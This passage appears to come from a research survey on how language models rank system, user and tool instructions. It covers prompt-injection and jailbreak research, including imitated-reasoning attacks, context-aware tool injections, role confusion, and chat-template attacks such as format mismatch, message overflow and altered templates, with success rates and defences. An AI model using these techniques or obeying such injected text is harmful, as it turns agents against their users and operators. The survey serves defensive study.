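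The approach is still current, although GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning and adds a developer level between system and user. In each task, a message from a higher role contains a simple rule, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and a message from a lower role is written to make the model break it. A short script rewards the model if its reply follows the rule. The rules are simple so that a failure reflects the model's priorities and not the difficulty of the task. A script does the grading because a model acting as judge can be wrong.

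After this training, GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user messages rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and its score on conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, and the science and mathematics scores support that. However, the model's preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and its win rate in chat against the older o1 model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

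Other researchers have looked for better conflicts to train on. In an example from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. To follow either instruction, the model must treat the other as text to process. Training on such pairs raised two open models' average rates of resisting conflicts by 18.0 and 10.5 points.

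Models also learn some of the hierarchy without special data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the assistant nearly always follows the system prompt in ordinary chat logs, so a model trained on those logs learns to do the same.

### Does the system label itself make a difference?

If the school's model answers in French, the label is only one possible reason. The model may tend to follow whichever instruction comes first, or find one of them easier. To separate these explanations, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (*How Language Models Choose Sides*, 2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in English or in Spanish, or with bullets or numbers. A program checked which instruction each reply obeyed.

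The researchers tested every pair of instructions under four conditions. In the first two, the model received only one of the instructions, in either the system message or the user message. In the third, the system message contained one instruction and the user message the other. The fourth, the control, put both instructions in a single user message. The researchers also swapped the two sides of each pair, since a model that prefers English would otherwise seem to give more authority to whichever message asked for English.

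Their measure, the System Authority Delta, subtracts the control from the conflict:

$$\text{SAD} = \text{SCR} - D_{\text{first}}$$

SCR is the share of conflicts in which the model follows the system message rather than the user. $D_{\text{first}}$ is the share of control trials in which it follows the instruction that comes first. Suppose the school's model answers in French in 60 of 100 conflicts, an SCR of 0.60. If it also answers in French in 60 of 100 control trials, where the student's message contains both instructions with the French one first, the SAD is zero and the system label has added nothing. If the control gives only 20 French answers, the SAD is +0.40, even though the SCR is the same.

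| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

All eight models followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone, so they were able to follow the instructions. When instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message only 10% of the time. Its SAD of −0.29 means that it followed the first instruction in at least 29% of the control trials, so moving that instruction into the system message made the model less likely to follow it. The model had still detected the conflict, since its internal activations predicted which instruction it would follow.

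A delta near zero is easier to explain for Gemma-3-27B, because its chat template has no system role and adds the system text to the user's message. About a third of its replies mentioned the contradictions, but the model still did not favour the system text.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also varied the wording of the system and user messages. When the user's message began by dismissing all earlier instructions, the two Llama models followed the system message in at most 2% of conflicts, while the three models with a clearly positive delta had no comparable drop. When the system message stated that it took priority, gpt-oss-20b followed it 27 points more often, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. The Llama models date from 2024, and the larger Gemma 4 models do much better. The conflicts all concern format, wording and style, so a high delta does not show that a model would hold to a safety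 rule.

### Is a user or a tool harder to overrule?

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested both kinds of conflict in *IH-BENCHMARK*, which has 2,688 scenarios. In 499, a user contradicts the system message, and in 1,824, a tool's output contains an instruction the user never gave. The other 365 are controls with no conflict. They ran 32 model configurations five times each. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of similar conflicts, cites an earlier version with 2,336 scenarios and 37 model variants.

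Some of the tool scenarios are full transcripts that already include a tool call and the tool's response, which contains the injection. The assistant message that calls the tool is fabricated, so every model receives the same injection. In other scenarios, the model works as a coding, shopping or health-support agent in a simulator and chooses its own tool calls. The injection is in the response from a tool that the task requires, and the agents called that tool in 98.3% of runs.

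| Model | Followed the system over the user | Followed the user over the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok 4.20 looked robust when users tried to override its system prompt, but tool outputs redirected it in more than a third of cases. A team that tested only user overrides would have missed this. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injection, even though Anthropic's format returns tool output in a marked block inside a user message. A model apparently does not need a separate tool role if it has learned what that block means.

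The kind of instruction also affected whether injections succeeded. Injections that told a health-support agent to close other people's tickets failed 94.0% of the time, while those that only changed the language of the reply succeeded more than half the time. A red team that uses harmless format changes as a stand-in for dangerous actions may therefore overestimate the danger, and one that tests only dangerous actions may wrongly conclude that the model ignores instructions in tool messages.

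A model could also pass some scenarios by refusing to do anything. To see how often this happened, McCauley and colleagues had a judge review 10,000 passing replies to tool injections. The judge found the user's task fully complete in 79.0% of them and substantially complete in another 16.8%, so refusal explains few of the passes.

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, found the opposite order of difficulty. Their benchmark, XIH-Bench, has 78,894 test instances in which the competing instructions are written in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese. It covers output formats, translation, a guarded access code and assigned personas. The score compares each model with itself:

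$$\text{HCR} = \frac{\text{score with the conflicting instruction}}{\text{score without it}}$$

A model that scores 90% on a task alone and 45% when a lower-priority instruction interferes has a hierarchy compliance rate (HCR) of 50%. Averaged over 13 models, the HCR was 45.2% for following system messages over user messages, 56.1% for system over tool and 60.9% for user over tool.

The two studies probably disagree because they tested different things. XIH-Bench includes many small open models and measures how much of a task a model still completes, whereas IH-Benchmark includes more leading commercial models and covers many more kinds of tool injection. Neither order of difficulty seems to hold for models in general, so a tester has to measure both kinds of conflict on the model being tested.

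The language of the instructions affected which one the models followed, although it should make no difference to authority. Twelve of the 13 models followed the higher-authority instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average increase across all 13 was 3.0 points. Moon and colleagues suggest that the change of language helps a model distinguish the sources, but they did not test this. English instructions also had an advantage. The average HCR was 43.2% when the system instruction was in French and the user's was in English, and 49.3% when the languages were reversed. GPT-5's HCR hardly varied, staying above 95% in every language. A red team that tests only in English could therefore get a misleading result for a product with a system prompt in another language.

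All three benchmarks barely test long conversations. McCauley and colleagues limit each scenario to one user turn, partly because authority can legitimately change over a conversation. If the language school adds a system message midway that switches the lesson to English, the scoring has to start counting answers in French as wrong. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) have begun to test longer conversations by placing zero, four or eight harmless turns between the system instruction and the conflicting message.

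Models also struggle when instructions have more levels of authority. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results from ManyIH-Bench, which gives each instruction an explicit rank and uses up to 12 ranks in one task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the ten models, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, despite scoring above 99% on tests with two levels.

### Tool messages as a way in

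The tool role is the usual route for prompt injection, because third parties write much of the text that tools return. Wallace and colleagues used a safe but crude defense, training their model to ignore every instruction in tool output. McCauley and colleagues point out that an operator may want the assistant to obey some tools, such as one that checks a user's permissions. Such a tool gets its authority from the operator's instructions in the system message, so a document merely presented as a permission check has no authority.

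Most injection tests use text written without knowledge of the conversation it will interrupt. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can read the agent's earlier, harmless conversation with its user, for example through a malicious plug-in, but cannot change it. The attacker can place one message in a tool's output. That message cites something true from the conversation, such as a task that failed, as a reason for an action the user never authorised.

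The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B as the target, the attack success rate was 20.3% for the benchmark's own injections and 33.8% for ContextLure's. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, the corresponding rates were 40.8% and 87.3%. The paper's abstract gives 67.4% as the attack success rate on AgentDojo, but in the results table that figure is the share of runs in which the agent still completed the user's own task.

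ContextLure's advantage over other recent attacks is small. ChatInject, which imitates the markers of the chat template, reached 32.3% on AgentDojo and 85.8% on InjecAgent. Most of ContextLure's effect also doesn't depend on reading the conversation. In a separate comparison, the full attack succeeded in 44.6% of cases, compared with 38.0% without the detail from the conversation and 29.5% without the persuasive framing. The earlier conversations were also artificial, each consisting of five messages written by a model.

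Even so, the attack exposes a gap in recorded tests. A test that gives the agent a fresh conversation and a stock injection cannot show what happens when an injection refers to real events in the agent's history. Defences that work on stock text may also be less effective against this attack. Of the five that Han and colleagues tried, a detector that screens for injections reduced the ASR from 44.6% to 6.2%, but marking off the tool's data only reduced it to 27.6%. They recommend checking each action against a separate record of what the user has permitted, since a detail can be true without authorising anything.

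### What a system prompt does to a test result

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the system prompt a red team gives it. *RAID* (2025) shows this on the 2023 model Llama-2-7B. The paper's attack succeeded nearly every time with no system prompt and in 60% of cases with a basic one. Three older attacks succeeded in 50%, 20% and 0% of cases with the basic prompt. A more elaborate prompt reduced the success rate of the most successful of these from 50% to 20%.

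Newer models' resistance to tool injections still depends on the system prompt, though to varying degrees. IH-Benchmark tested injections with no warning in the system prompt, a brief warning that tool outputs are untrusted, and a detailed one. On average, models resisted 63.4% of injections with no warning, 69.3% with the brief warning and 76.2% with the detailed one. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% with no warning to 88.9% with the detailed one, so its reported injection success rate could be 69% or 11% depending on the prompt. Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level, 31.6%, but reached only 35.2% with the detailed warning.

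Stricter wording also made models more likely to follow the system prompt over the user. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule. It dropped to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal to give. In that version, a reply passed only if it also contained the prescribed refusal, so the drop does not mean that models broke the original rule more often.

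A system prompt gives operators a real but uneven defence. OpenAI found that adding safety rules to the system prompt made its trained model refuse more disallowed requests without becoming less helpful overall. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) concludes that examples of safe answers help when the system prompt gives the model a role to play, but weaken the defence when the prompt describes a task.

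Red teams can treat each combination of model and system prompt as a separate target. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) did this with one small Gemma 3 model, running 2,622 attack prompts under each of 100 system prompts. Few red teams will test that many combinations, but a team testing a product can at least use that product's system prompt.

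Attackers can exploit the system message when they can write it themselves. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) reports that attacker-written developer messages could weaken the safety behaviour of several commercial models, and that the same approach also worked in the system role. The hierarchy does not prevent this, because it ranks the attacker's text highest. *When Context Gets Root* argues that a model trained to trust a privileged label gives more influence to any text that carries it. Training a model to respect its system prompt could therefore make this attack more effective, unless the developer also trains it to refuse harmful requests from every role.

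How realistic the attack is depends on whether the attacker can write the system or developer message. Customers of a developer interface usually can, while people using a finished chatbot normally cannot. An attack success rate measured with an attacker's system prompt is therefore a fair estimate of what a malicious customer could do, but it may greatly overstate the risk from the chatbot's ordinary users.

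## Why can text in one role pass for text in another?

An attacker who cannot write a system message can still write text that resembles a message from a more trusted role. For example, a web page reaches an agent as a tool message, but a sentence on it may read like a user's request. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that such sentences work because models judge who wrote a text mainly by how it sounds and give the role label little weight, an error they call role confusion. If they are right, a model could follow the instruction hierarchy faithfully and still obey the web page, because it has placed the page's text at the wrong level of that hierarchy. Benchmarks of conflicting instructions can't distinguish this error from disobeying the hierarchy, since both produce the same reply.

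### Measuring which role a model perceives

To separate the two, Ye and colleagues looked inside the model. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers and uses it to predict some property of the token. Here the property is the token's role, and the probe chooses among system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the probability of role $r$ is

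$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's Userness and the probability of the tool role its Toolness. The probability of the reasoning role is its CoTness, after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning.

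In ordinary chats, the role tags (the control tokens and role names that the chat template puts around a message) almost always match the style of the text. For example, text with user tags is often a short question, and text with reasoning tags reads like notes. A probe trained on such chats could score well just by recognising questions, and nobody could tell whether it had learned the tags or the style.

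Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text that were not chats and made five copies of each, one in each role's tags, for a total of 1,250 sequences per model. Because the same passage appears under every role, the probe cannot identify the role from the words and can learn only how the tags change the passage's activations. The researchers left the tags' own activations out of the training data. They also added filler where a template would otherwise have placed one role later in the sequence than the others.

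### When tags and style disagree

The first test used gpt-oss-20b and a two-turn conversation about growing tomatoes that included the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues ran the conversation three times with different tags and measured the average CoTness of the reasoning.

| Tags | CoTness of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

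With correct tags, the user's text scored only 3% and the assistant's 5%, so the probe worked on a real chat even though it had not been trained on one. Although the probe had learned only the effect of tags, the score hardly changed when the tags were removed. Reasoning-like style apparently produces much the same activations as a reasoning tag. When style and tag conflicted, the scores followed the style, and reasoning inside user tags had a Userness of just 2%.

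Ye and colleagues then repeated the comparison on four models with 200 conversations, this time putting everything in tool tags. This resembles a prompt injection in which a web page contains a user-like command. The results for the user's text were:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
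| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points, far too little to change the result. If the tags decided the role, Userness in tool tags would be close to zero and Toolness close to 100%.

In gpt-oss-20b, text could pass for system text because of its position. Text near the start of the sequence scored close to 100% as system text whatever its tags, and later text scored lower. When Ye and colleagues placed the model's real system prompt at token 100, with its proper tags, it scored about 5%. This could be a problem for system messages added midway through a conversation, although they tested only one model and expect others to differ.

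### From misread text to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues next tested whether role confusion changes what models do. Their attack, imitated reasoning, adds text to a user message or a tool's output. The text is written to sound like the model's own reasoning, ending with the conclusion that the request is allowed. A model that went by the tags would treat this text as someone else's argument. Six OpenAI models had given harmful answers to at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With imitated reasoning, the average attack success rate on 313 harmful requests was about 60%, ranging from 17% on the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models. These models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues expect later safety training to catch this particular pattern.

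Two variations suggest that the models mistook the text for their own thinking and weren't simply persuaded by it. Replacing a plausible justification with an absurd one made almost no difference, with ASRs of 63% and 60%, but rewording the same argument in ordinary prose cut the ASR from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's CoTness was 79% before the rewording, higher than the 68% average for the model's genuine reasoning, and 29% afterward.

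Rewording a paragraph changes many things at once, so an experiment with ordinary agent injections gives cleaner evidence. Ye and colleagues used the same planted command throughout, which told the agent to send out a private file, and varied only the text around it. They wrote 212 of these frames, some attributing the command to the user, some to a tool, and some to no source. In 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, the ASR rose from 2% in the group where the command had the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness also predicted success among frames that declared the same role. In their regression, a ten-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

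### Why ordinary training leaves the mistake in place

A model could reliably identify a message's role by finding the most recent control token that opens a message and reading the role name after it, since control tokens should never appear inside a message's content. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a two-layer transformer could do this. In ordinary training data, however, user messages and tool output each have a recognizable style, so guessing from style works just as well, and training gives the model no reason to prefer the reliable method. The two methods give different results only when an attacker writes text in the style of a role other than its labeled one.

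Edelman and colleagues reproduced this in a small two-layer model, using artificial conversations in which each role tended to use different tokens. After ordinary training, the model identified roles by content. After further training to resist user-like content in tool messages, it relied on structure instead, but it could not distinguish real control tokens from ordinary text arranged to look like them. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B had a similar outcome. Training against misleading content gave little protection against forged control tokens, and training against forged tokens gave none against misleading content.

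Commercial models don't all rely on the same cues. Edelman and colleagues showed models conversations with either misleading content or fake structure and asked whether a given message was a tool result. Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The claim that style overrides tags therefore fits some models much better than others. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found that real control tokens have an effect of their own in three of four open model families.

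### Recognising a role or remembering an attack

Suppose an agent reads a web page and ignores a planted command to upload a password file. It may have recognised that the command came from the page, which Ye and colleagues call role perception, or it may have recognised a kind of request that its safety training taught it to refuse, which they call attack memorisation. An agent with role perception would also ignore a new kind of command, but one that relies on memorisation might obey it. Both agents get the same score on a benchmark of known attacks.

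New attacks can succeed far more often than known ones. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested gpt-oss-20b on the stock injections of the InjecAgent benchmark, and none succeeded. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to rewrite injections until they worked, and the ASR rose to 97%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 0% to 36%. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which describes OpenAI's training on conflicts between roles, reports that the trained GPT-5 Mini saturated an internal set of fixed injections, but this result doesn't show how the model resists them.

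Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorisation. The IH-Benchmark results fit this view, since agents resisted dangerous tool injections far more often than injections that only changed the reply's language. An agent that relied only on the source would have ignored both. But the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a new attack can succeed either when the model misidentifies the source or when it identifies it correctly and obeys anyway. Probes also need access to a model's activations, so Ye and colleagues could not use them on closed models such as Claude, which has one of the best records against injections.

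Memorisation may also have a drawback. A model trained to discount text that sounds like reasoning must also discount its own reasoning, unless it can distinguish its own from the imitation. Ye, commenting online as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks already has this effect. He has noticed that models which detect tampering with their own replies also tend to resist injections better, but he calls this anecdotal.

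A red team would learn more by testing the same harmless instruction in a user message and in a tool message, using several wordings. A model that distinguishes roles should follow the instruction in the user message and ignore it in the tool message, whatever the wording. Because the instruction is harmless, the model could get little help from recognizing attacks it saw in training.

### How much can the probes prove?

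Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but the rise from 2% to 70% comes from only one. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and measured how much injected text resembled system text. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance level.

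| Signal | Successful attacks, Qwen / Gemma | Failed attacks, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to system text | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.64 |

Successful injections looked more like privileged text than failed ones did, which supports the theory, though the difference on Gemma was small. On both models, shifts in attention identified successful attacks better than this resemblance did. Gupta and Tembey caution that any of these scores may partly reflect the wording or length of the attacks.

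A probe can also predict success without measuring its cause. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, qualitatively reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, then changed the activations directly on 16 harmful questions to test whether the probe measures a cause. Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness but not the ASR. However, a direction built specifically to change compliance also had almost no effect, so the method was too weak to settle the question. Replacing the activations of imitated reasoning with those of the reworded version lowered the ASR from 75% to 25%, but so did random changes of the same size. About 95% of the difference between the two versions lay outside the directions that the probe uses for roles.

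Ye replied that the probe directions only measure role confusion, and that the causal claim rests mainly on the agent trials in which the command was fixed. Whatever the frames changed in those trials must vary with real role tags, respond to declarations of role, and affect compliance. He argues that only role perception, or some part of it, meets all three conditions.

User and tool tags differ both in who is speaking and in whether the text is an instruction or data, so high Userness might instead mean that the text is to be obeyed, rather than that the user wrote it. Other researchers have since shifted gpt-oss-20b's activations for an injected command from the tool-declared version towards the user-declared one. The attack success rate rose from almost zero to nearly 80%, well above the effect of random changes. This is good evidence that the representation affects behaviour, but it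 does not show which of the two meanings it has. The experiment did not cover imitated reasoning, so whether the representation affects behaviour there remains an open question.

### Building the separation into the model

If style can override tags, developers can mark the source of text with a signal that no text can imitate. The application can usually identify which tokens came from a tool, and a modified model can use that information directly. *ASIDE* (2025) does this at the input by representing a word differently in instructions than in data.

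Shilov and colleagues instead modify attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A model has many attention heads working in parallel. Their method gives each head a learned gate between 0 and 1 for each kind of source, multiplies the attention weights on text from that source by the gate, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a command planted in a page. If its gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the command's share drops from 50% to about 9%. Other heads can still attend to the page, so the model can still summarise it.

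On gpt-oss-20b, the best of the trained attackers succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 85% against SecAlign (a defence that fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in data), and 10% with the gates. Shilov and colleagues also built role probes using Ye and colleagues' method. With the gates, the model represented tool output more accurately as tool output, and injected text had lower Userness, as the role-confusion theory would predict.

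The comparison also exposed a failure that single-turn tests would miss. In three-turn conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, the SecAlign version completed only 43% of the second turn's instructions when that turn contained untrusted data. It sometimes continued the first turn's task. The gated version stayed near 100%. Both defences were trained on the same single-turn examples, so SecAlign's fine-tuning had apparently produced behaviour that did not suit longer chats.

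But with the gates, Llama-3.3-70B completed only 18% of tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing agent tasks, down from 34%. Attackers with full access to gpt-oss-20b's weights could still reach a 50% ASR, though they needed about three times as much computation. *ASIDE* did worse in the same study, and its gpt-oss-20b version almost entirely lost the ability to call tools. Shilov and colleagues had adapted it to that model themselves, so the result may not reflect the method at its best.

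Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, add a source label to every token and a penalty on attention to untrusted tokens. They report attack success rates near zero on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which remained about as useful in general as the original models. But in their injection training data, the untrusted label covers only the planted command, while the document around it counts as permitted text. A real application cannot identify where the command begins, so it would have to label the whole page as untrusted, and the model might then neglect content that the user needs.

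A more radical design, *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), replaces the single sequence with separate streams for system, user and assistant text. It lowered the attack success rate on nearly every injection benchmark without security training. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation. The proof does not limit how rare successful attacks can become.

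Even perfect separation between roles would not establish which sources a model should trust. A user who asks an agent to install a program may want it to follow the instructions on the program's web page, and an agent that treats every page only as data would fail at the task.

Role probes can also flag text that impersonates another role, because the server has a record of each message's true role and can compare it with the role the probe reads from the model. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole conversations filled with random tokens and used them to flag tool output that the model represented as coming from another role. These probes separated clean from injected text almost perfectly and outperformed probes modelled on Ye and colleagues' version. However, they detect only impersonation, so they would miss an injected instruction that the model follows while still representing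 it as tool output.

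## What happens when an attacker breaks or imitates the chat template?

When a web page imitates a user, the chat template's control tokens still mark every message correctly, but the model treats the page's text as if the user had written it. An attacker can also tamper with the control tokens by omitting them, changing them, or typing extra ones into a message. How well this works depends mostly on who assembles the token stream. A person running a downloaded model chooses every token, whereas a person using a chatbot's website supplies only the text of the user messages.

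### A format that binds only the model

Jiang and colleagues named the basic weakness ChatBug. A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests in the one rigid format of its training conversations, but users don't have to follow that format. If the software passes along input in another format, the model will still continue it, but may no longer refuse harmful requests.

The two ChatBug attacks change different parts of the usual input, $b \oplus r_u \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_a$, in which the template surrounds the message $m$ with begin, end and role tokens. In a format mismatch, the sender keeps the message and alters the template:

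$$x' = b' \oplus r_u' \oplus m \oplus e' \oplus b' \oplus r_a'$$

Each primed symbol stands for a changed or omitted token. If the sender omits all these tokens, the model receives only the request, with no sign that a user wrote it or that an assistant should answer.

In a message overflow, the template stays as it was, but the sender's text runs on into the assistant's slot:

$$x' = b \oplus r_u \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_a \oplus s$$

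Here $s$ is the start of the reply the attacker wants. Suppose the user asks for the capital of Australia and $s$ is "The capital is Syd". The most likely continuation completes "Sydney", even if the model would answer "Canberra" without $s$. The same formula applies to prefill through a permitted interface.

To test how much the template matters, Jiang and colleagues compared the probability of a harmful opening with and without control tokens, over 50 instructions. Removing the tokens raised that probability by a factor of about $10^{10}$. The effect is less dramatic than this number suggests, because the openings were up to ten tokens long and a tenfold rise at each token would be enough to produce it. Success rates are easier to interpret, since a tiny probability can still be small after such an increase.

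### The 2024 results

Jiang and colleagues sent the 520 AdvBench instructions to eight models. The table gives the ASR as judged by Llama Guard 2, and the last column shows the best of three overflow variants.

| Model | Plain request | Control tokens removed | Message overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% |
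| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not tested | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not tested | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not tested | 48.1% |

The table has gaps because Claude's and Gemini's interfaces gave customers no access to the template, so nobody outside the companies could remove it. GPT-3.5 was open to the attack only because Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's own interface, let customers write the whole prompt, including the template. The overflow attack on Claude used prefill, which Anthropic offered as a feature at the time, so its figures do not show that anyone broke into the template.

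Llama-2 was the most resistant on its own, but removing its control tokens made other jailbreaks much more effective. GPTFuzzer, which automatically rewrites jailbreak prompts, succeeded against Llama-2 7.3% of the time with the chat template and 83.3% without it.

Some of the mismatch successes came from models that had stopped working properly. On Vicuna without control tokens, 90.6% of replies contained no stock refusal, but Llama Guard classified only 40.4% as harmful, so about half were neither refusals nor harmful. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *TemplateFuzz* and found a likely reason. Without its template, Llama-3-8B sometimes produced meaningless repetition, and its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 30.2%.

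Llama-3 gave harmful replies to at most 1.5% of requests with either of two templates borrowed from other models, compared with 50.0% with no template. Jiang and colleagues concluded that safety training transfers between templates, but their other results make this hard to accept as a general rule, since a borrowed template produced an attack success rate of 37.9% on Vicuna and 77.7% on GPT-3.5.

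Training experiments also suggest a link between refusals and the template. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to copy larger ones on harmless tasks, with or without the chat template, and then tested all of them with it. Gemma-2-2B complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before this training, 19.2% after training without the template, and 51.4% after training with it. Training on harmless tasks in the chat format had apparently displaced some of the refusals that the model had learned in that format. The rate was 18.3% when the small model used the chat template and the larger one did not, which fits poorly with Budathoki and colleagues' view that the small model's training format is mainly to blame.

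### Do the attacks still work?

By late 2025, the original attacks had become much less effective in at least one setting. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested them on Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B and Phi-4, using 440 unsafe requests. Plain requests succeeded 28.0% of the time on average, compared with 29.0% for message overflow and 25.6% for format mismatch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that newer models have been trained so heavily on their templates that a damaged one no longer disrupts them. They also note that most large platforms have withdrawn the raw completion interfaces that format mismatch requires.

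Overflow failed for a structural reason. In this test the sender typed the whole attack into a user message, and the server then applied its template as usual:

$$x' = b \oplus r_u \oplus (m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_a \oplus s) \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_a$$

The brackets enclose what the sender typed. The server closes that message and opens a new one for the assistant, so $s$ no longer comes last. The model receives a half-finished reply, followed by a new message in which it can refuse. This protection is accidental, however, and Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for the added tokens. It averaged 62.0% on the same four models.

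Shen and colleagues got less reassuring results when they removed the template from six smaller models. The attack success rate (ASR) was 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, 12.5% on Qwen3-8B and 21.5% on Gemma-3-4B, but 67.1% on Llama-3-8B and 73.1% on DeepSeek-7B. Qwen3-8B also reversed the pattern seen on Llama-3, with ASRs of 56.7% and 37.5% in two borrowed templates. Evidently, a model's release date does not reliably predict how it behaves outside its own format.

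TemplateFuzz makes smaller changes, keeping the template's overall shape but altering parts such as the system text, the role names or the delimiters between messages. Across twelve open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the best altered template for each model succeeded on an average of 90.5% of the AdvBench instructions. The average rises to 98.2% if success means that any of the best five templates works. Plain requests succeeded less than 3% of the time on eleven of the twelve models.

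With the altered templates, these models' accuracy on 1,140 general-knowledge questions fell by an average of 1.1%, compared with more than 9.5% for the ChatBug mismatches. A model can evidently lose its refusals while staying competent, which is worse than if it became incoherent.

The attack's name somewhat overstates the importance of control tokens. On Llama-2-7B, changing only the delimiters gave an ASR of 55.2%, and changing only the role names gave 27.3%. Changing only the wording of user and assistant messages, which is more like an ordinary jailbreak than like damaging the format, gave 60.4%.

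Shen and colleagues also scored replies with text-matching rules that wrongly counted 8.0% of harmless replies as successes in a hand-labelled sample. If such errors were independent, a model that gave only harmless replies would still be scored as failing about a third of the requests when one success in five attempts is enough ($1 - 0.92^5 \approx 0.34$). The low rates for plain requests suggest that the rules rarely misclassify ordinary refusals, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but the 90.5% figure is safer to quote.

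Shen and colleagues also tested five commercial models whose templates they could not change. Instead, they took templates from open models in the same families, altered them, and pasted the text into their messages. On 100 requests, the best single template succeeded 40% of the time on Qwen-Plus, 51% on DeepSeek-Chat, 55% on GPT-4, 69% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 100% on DeepSeek-Reasoner. They did not report results for the same wording without the template markers, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the imitated format. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also well behind the models that OpenAI and Google now offer.

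### False turns in an ordinary chat box

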